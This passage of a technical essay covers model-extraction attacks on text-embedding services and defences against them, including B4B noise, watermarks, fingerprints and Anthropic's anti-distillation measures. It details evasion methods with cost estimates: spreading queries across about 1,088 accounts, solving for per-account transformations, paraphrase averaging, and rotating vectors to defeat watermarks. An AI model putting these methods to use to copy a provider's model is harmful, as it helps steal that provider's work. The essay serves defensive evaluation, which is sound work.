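B4B divides the space into $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ regions, called buckets, using random projections. One can picture twelve random planes through the space, with a vector's bucket depending on which side of each plane it lies. The provider counts the share $E$ of buckets that an account's vectors have reached and adds noise with standard deviation

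$$\sigma=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,E/\beta}-1\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of buckets the provider considers too many, $\alpha$ is the noise at that share, and $\lambda$ keeps the noise low below it. Dubiński and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, which makes $\sigma$ about $10^{7.5E-6}$. An account gets noise of about 0.0002 when it has reached 30 percent of the buckets, 0.006 at 50 percent and 1 at 80 percent. In their tests, classifiers did no better than guessing when the noise was about 0.5.

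After 50,000 queries, the simple image tasks had reached less than 30 percent of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet images reached 80 percent. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so random guessing scores 10 percent.

| Who sent the queries | No defence | B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user with CIFAR-10 images | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier with 50,000 ImageNet images | 65.2% | 35.7% |
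| Copier with 100,000 ImageNet images | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier with 100,000 images from LAION, a web collection | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Copier with two accounts, 50,000 ImageNet images each | not listed | 39.6% |
| Copier with six accounts, about 16,700 ImageNet images each | not listed | 26.6% |

With B4B, the copier with one account did worse after sending more queries. The copies still reached about 70 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, compared with 89 percent for undefended copies. Adding the same noise to everyone's vectors hurt honest users and copiers alike. Noise of 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than one percent for both groups, while noise of 10 lowered it by between 15 and more than 40 percent.

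### Getting round B4B with many accounts

A copier could open several accounts and keep each one's coverage low. B4B counters this by applying a different secret transformation to each account's vectors, such as shuffling a vector's numbers or multiplying it by a random matrix and adding a constant. The copier then has to convert all the vectors into one space before training on them.

Dubiński and colleagues had each account send the same 10,000 images, then fitted a linear conversion between two accounts' replies. They conclude that more accounts make copying harder, and that with ten accounts no usable data remains. But they allowed the copier 100,000 queries in total, and ten accounts sending 10,000 images each use all of them. A copier who can send more queries, or who needs fewer shared inputs, would have queries left to collect usable data.

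Far fewer shared inputs may be enough, judging by the algebra. Without noise, a copier can solve for the conversion the same way it would for a linear head, using 1,025 shared texts for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Suppose a copier sends 2,000 shared texts and 8,000 new ones from each account, and keeps each account's new texts to one subject. If the shared texts fell into buckets at random, they would occupy about 39 percent of the buckets, and the noise under B4B's settings would be only about 0.0008. Collecting 8.7 million new pairs would take 1,088 accounts and 25 percent more queries, which raises the bill from $68 to $85.

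This attack may work less well than expected from the arithmetic. The copier with six accounts had about 50,000 different images, but its copy scored only 26.6 percent, while a copy trained on as many images without the defence scored 65.2 percent. Each account had sampled all of ImageNet, so a likely cause is that converting the vectors magnified their noise. Accounts that kept to one subject would receive less noise, but the main experiments didn't test this.

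The accounts could also cost more than the queries, since 1,088 accounts at $5 each would cost $5,440. B4B may therefore protect against a well-informed copier mostly by forcing the copier to open many accounts, so a provider who adopts it should also make accounts hard to open in bulk.

Search customers face two problems that the tests don't cover. The honest users in the tests trained linear classifiers, which can adjust to any invertible matrix, but search customers rely on cosine similarity, which such a matrix can change. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) have similarity 0, but doubling the first number of each raises it to 0.58. To preserve similarities, a provider has to use rotations, reflections or shuffles. The second problem is that these transformations also suit a copier, because undoing them doesn't magnify noise.

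The other problem is that an honest customer may submit very varied texts. A company that indexes a general news archive or a slice of the web will cover much of the embedding space, so B4B would add noise to its vectors as if the company were copying the model.

### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Defences such as PRADA only watch queries and decide whom to block. Karchmer (2022), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asked whether such a defence could have a general proof of security. The proof would have to show that the defence is complete, meaning that it lets honest clients use the model freely, and sound, meaning that nobody it lets through can reconstruct the model.

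Karchmer proved that an efficient defence can't have both for every model that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, assuming that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. In this problem, someone picks a secret string of bits $s$ and publishes many random strings $a$, each with the bit

$$b = a\cdot s + e \pmod 2.$$

For example, if $s = 101$ and $a = 111$, then $a \cdot s = 2$, which is 0 modulo 2. The error $e$ is usually 0 but sometimes 1, which flips the answer. Without errors, anyone could solve for $s$ from about as many equations as $s$ has bits. Cryptographers believe that with errors, nobody can efficiently distinguish the published bits from coin flips. Karchmer needs a strong version of this assumption, in which even algorithms that run for almost exponential time fail.

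The proof builds on *Covert Learning* by Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in which a learner sends chosen queries through an untrusted intermediary. Roughly, the learner combines secret bit strings and flips some of the bits at random, so that each query looks like a random input. Because the learner knows how the queries relate to one another, it can work out the model from the replies. The intermediary sees the same queries and replies but learns nothing useful from them. If honest clients send random inputs, a defence that lets them through must also let this learner through.

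The theorem shows that a vendor can't offer a general proof that watching queries stops extraction, unless the proof restricts the models or the clients, or the theorem's assumption is false. It doesn't show that PRADA or B4B fails on a real encoder, because it concerns decision trees with bit strings as inputs and honest clients whose queries follow a simple known distribution, which English text does not. It also doesn't cover a provider who changes the replies, as B4B does, or caps queries below the number the attack needs.

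Copying a text encoder takes no such disguise, because ordinary web passages and search questions are enough.

### Watermarks and the attacks on them

A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds to its vectors, hoping that a copy will learn it. If a competitor later offers a suspicious encoder, the provider sends it test texts and looks for the pattern. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces how these schemes developed for embedding services.

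The earliest was EmbMarker, from 2023. The provider chooses a secret set of moderately common words as triggers and a secret vector $e_w$. When a text contains triggers, the provider mixes the secret vector into the text's own vector $e_o$, giving it more weight $u$ if there are more triggers, and scales the result back to length 1:

$$e_p=\frac{(1-u)\,e_o+u\,e_w}{\lVert(1-u)\,e_o+u\,e_w\rVert}.$$

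With $e_o = (0.8, 0.6)$, $e_w = (0, 1)$ and $u = 0.25$, the customer receives about (0.65, 0.76). The vector's similarity to the secret vector $e_w$ rises from 0.60 to 0.76. To check a suspect model, the provider tests whether its vectors for texts full of triggers lie closer to $e_w$ than its vectors for texts without triggers.

All the marked vectors move toward the same point, which makes the mark easier to find. The CSE attack (clustering, selection and elimination) removes the mark while preserving the quality of the vectors. WARDEN, a repair proposed in the same paper as CSE, uses several sets of triggers and several secret vectors. Another scheme, EspeW, changes only a small part of each vector, so that marked vectors have less in common.

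Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, then removed the EmbMarker and WARDEN watermarks by rewriting the texts. The copier paraphrases each text several times, embeds the paraphrases and averages their vectors. Paraphrasing removes many trigger words. If a trigger survives in only one of five paraphrases, the average contains roughly a fifth of the watermark. The attack evaded the watermarks in most of the setups Shetty tried, but using five paraphrases takes five times as many queries, and the copier must also generate the paraphrases.

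In WET, Shetty's repair, the provider multiplies every vector by a secret matrix $T$ instead of using triggers, and customers receive only the results. To check a suspect, the provider applies a matrix that reverses $T$ to the suspect's vectors and measures their similarity to its own originals. Paraphrasing doesn't help the copier, because every vector carries the mark, and Shetty reports nearly perfect detection after such attacks. Li and colleagues object that WET noticeably distorts the vectors and relies heavily on one matrix.

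Their own scheme, SemMark, published in December 2025, ties the watermark to the text's meaning. It divides the embedding space with random planes, much as B4B does, and marks only the vectors in some of the regions. A small neural network computes a different mark for each vector, giving similar marks to similar texts. Vectors with few close neighbours get stronger marks. The provider can check a suspected copy with ordinary sentences, so odd wording doesn't reveal the test.

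If the provider compares vectors directly, a copier can evade all five schemes by rotating all of the copy's vectors by a secret matrix $Q$, which doesn't affect search. In WET, the provider would then apply the reverse of $T$ to $QTe_o$ and get something quite different from $e_o$. A copy may also return vectors of a different length, as some of Tamber and colleagues' copies did.

The provider could first align the suspect's vectors with its own, but a good alignment doesn't prove copying, because Gorbett and Jana found that a linear map can align even encoders from different companies fairly well.

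### Fingerprints and false alarms

A fingerprint uses properties the encoder already has, so honest customers get unchanged vectors. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (October 2025) treats each model's vectors as a cloud of points, aligns the two clouds and measures how closely their shapes match. Rotating, enlarging or shifting a cloud doesn't change its shape, so these changes shouldn't hide a copy.

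Independently trained encoders also produce embedding clouds with similar shapes, which allowed Jha and colleagues to translate between them without any shared texts. A shape test therefore has to show that two models are more alike than independent models of the same quality would be.

Dataset inference, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, uses the training data instead. An encoder's vectors for its own training examples follow a slightly different distribution from its vectors for new examples, and a copy inherits this difference. An independent encoder shouldn't show the difference, but it might if both companies trained on the same web pages, so the provider needs training data that nobody else has.

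Watermark papers often report a p-value. In SemMark, the provider calculates the similarity between each of the suspect's vectors and the corresponding mark, then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the similarities from marked regions with those from unmarked regions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that an accused company is innocent.

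An innocent encoder can fail this test because texts in different regions deal with different subjects, and the encoder may match the provider's more closely on some subjects than on others. More test texts make the problem worse because the test then flags smaller gaps. At the 5 percent level, it flags a gap of about 0.12 between the two cumulative distributions with 250 texts in each group, and a gap of 0.02 with 10,000 in each.

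A provider should therefore run the test on many encoders that it knows were not copied from its own, including some that started from the same open model, and report how many the test flags. Shetty did a related check by running WET's detection on copies of an unwatermarked model.

Even a reliable test only works if the provider can query the suspected copy. The provider can test a competitor that sells embeddings, but not a company that uses its copy internally to search its own documents.

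### What carries over from Anthropic's measures

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic said that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) bases this on "early evidence". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the text Claude writes while working out an answer. The claim rests on Anthropic's own measurements, which can't include data taken by copiers it never noticed.

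许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of protection:

- Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning. API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the conversation history of its newest models, which copiers had done to extract protected reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.
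- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

The first layer works because customers can use Claude without seeing all of its reasoning, but hiding the reasoning only slows a copier down. In a test that 许 reports, a model trained on summaries still scored 71.8 percent on a programming benchmark, compared with 80.4 percent for one trained on Claude's full reasoning.

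An embedding API has no such by-product to withhold, because the vector is what the customer pays for. The layer is more relevant to services that return more than customers need. For example, a provider of an encrypted classifier can return a label instead of scores, or withhold the alignment map of a protocol like HELIX from the client.

A classifier for suspicious requests would also have less evidence to use, since a web passage sent by a copier looks the same as one sent by a search company. The provider would have to judge whole accounts, and even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the accounts it flags could be honest. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and the detector catches 90 percent of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts. For every 10,000 accounts, it would flag about ten honest ones and, on average, 0.9 copiers. More than nine out of ten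 flagged accounts would be honest, so the provider would need to investigate before banning anyone.

The third layer carries over best. An embedding provider can give new accounts low limits, raise them as customers build a record, and remove linked accounts together. The provider has to respond quickly, because a copier could collect 8.7 million pairs in just over an hour at the highest rate limit OpenAI lists.

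A fall of 90 to 99 percent would also protect an encoder less than it might seem. It would still leave a copier with 87,000 to 870,000 of the 8.7 million pairs. With 100,000 pairs instead of all 8.7 million, Tamber and colleagues' smaller copy of Cohere's model scored only about four points lower on familiar questions, and the copy of OpenAI's model about nine points lower.

These measures are also expensive. Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. 许 reports that the company pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is easier for a provider.

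### Lessons from tests on text generators

In 2026, several groups studied how to test defences against distillation of text generators. These defences usually change the reasoning that a model shows. The groups' findings about testing also apply to embeddings, although the defences mostly don't.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested only a copier who trains on whatever the API returns, and treats its results as upper bounds on the protection. A better-informed copier could identify the defence and adapt to it, for example by sending the same query twice to see which defence is running. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found in November that studies still largely assume a copier who doesn't adapt. Its own defence withstood DIPPER, a paraphrasing program that Shetty had also used against watermarks. Adaptive attacks can therefore fail, but the result of one attack is little evidence of how a defence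 will perform against another.

Testing every defence with the same attack can also mislead. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared a defence that deletes important sentences from the reasoning with antidistillation sampling, which steers the model toward wording that is less useful for training. The copier could ask each question four times and keep one reply. Keeping the longest correct reply worked against the deletion defence. Antidistillation sampling tends to make replies longer and more repetitive, so against that defence the copier kept the shortest and filtered out repetition. This raised the share of correct answers in its training data from 36.6 to 71.8 percent, and the copy's accuracy from 5.8 to 9.2 percent. A test that always kept the longest reply would have made antidistillation sampling look stronger than it was.

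*The Distillation Game* (2026) turns this into a rule. It treats copying as a game in which the defender chooses a defence and the copier makes its best response, which may include filtering its data or giving more weight to the most useful replies. It scores the defence against that response. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that defences were much less effective against a copier who filtered or reweighted data in this way. It also notes that finding good new prompts and making more API calls have very different costs, so one query count can't describe an attacker's budget. For text embeddings, texts are free and calls are cheap, but accounts may not be cheap.

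Testers can also overlook damage to honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a model with antidistillation sampling could give the right final answer while its reasoning switched into another language. A test that checked only the answers would have missed this. Similarly, the honest users in B4B's tests only trained classifiers, so those tests don't show whether the defence harms search.

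### A test for an embedding service

A provider can run the following test on its own encoder before adopting a defence, and a reviewer can ask for the results.

1. **Describe the attacker.** It knows how the defence works, including the formulas and settings, but not secret random values such as an account's rotation. State its budget for queries, accounts, computing and time separately. One reasonable choice is $1,000 for queries, 1,000 accounts, $1,000 for computing and one month.
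2. **Copy the undefended encoder with the same budget.** Without this baseline, nobody can tell how much the defence achieved.
3. **Attack the defended encoder in several ways.** Start with a copier who ignores the defence, then add attacks designed for it, as in the table below. Let the testers adjust their attacks after seeing the first results, and report the most successful one instead of an average.
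4. **Include demanding honest customers.** At least one should have a large and varied collection, and one should search among many similar documents. Report the worst-affected customer as well as the average.
5. **Count false alarms.** If none of 3,000 honest accounts triggers the defence, the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent. With 300 accounts, the same result only supports a rate below 1 percent.

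| Defence | Attacks to try | What honest customers might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, rounded or noisy vectors | Train on more pairs; average repeated queries; repair the vectors as Ren and colleagues did | The correct order of similar documents |
| Noise that grows with coverage | Keep each account to one subject | Accuracy for varied collections |
| A different transformation for each account | Send shared texts and solve for the conversion; align the vectors without shared texts | Correct cosine similarities; the ability to combine accounts |
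| Watermark | Paraphrase the inputs; rotate or shorten the copy's vectors | Accuracy of marked vectors |
| Query cap | Select the most useful texts; use many accounts | The ability to index a large collection quickly |

For watermarks and fingerprints, the tester should also report how many copies the check finds and how many innocent encoders it flags.

The tester can use the same measurement for the copy and for honest customers. For a set of test questions, the tester records the top ten documents that the undefended encoder returns, then counts how many of them an honest customer still gets from the defended service and how many the copier gets from the copy. The copier should embed both questions and documents in one run. In another, the copier should embed only the questions and search an existing index, because copies can work much better that way. If the vectors have been rotated,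 the copier should align them with that index first.

Suppose a defence lets honest customers keep 97 percent of their top-ten results and lowers the best copy's agreement with the original from 70 to 60 percent. The provider can then replace the defence with plain noise, adjust the noise until honest customers keep the same 97 percent, and repeat the attacks. If agreement also falls to 60 percent, the more complicated defence has no advantage over plain noise.

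The tester should also work out what it would cost the copier to get back to 70 percent. If 1,088 accounts and $85 in queries are enough, that cost depends mainly on the price of an account, and the provider may do better to focus on checking who opens accounts.
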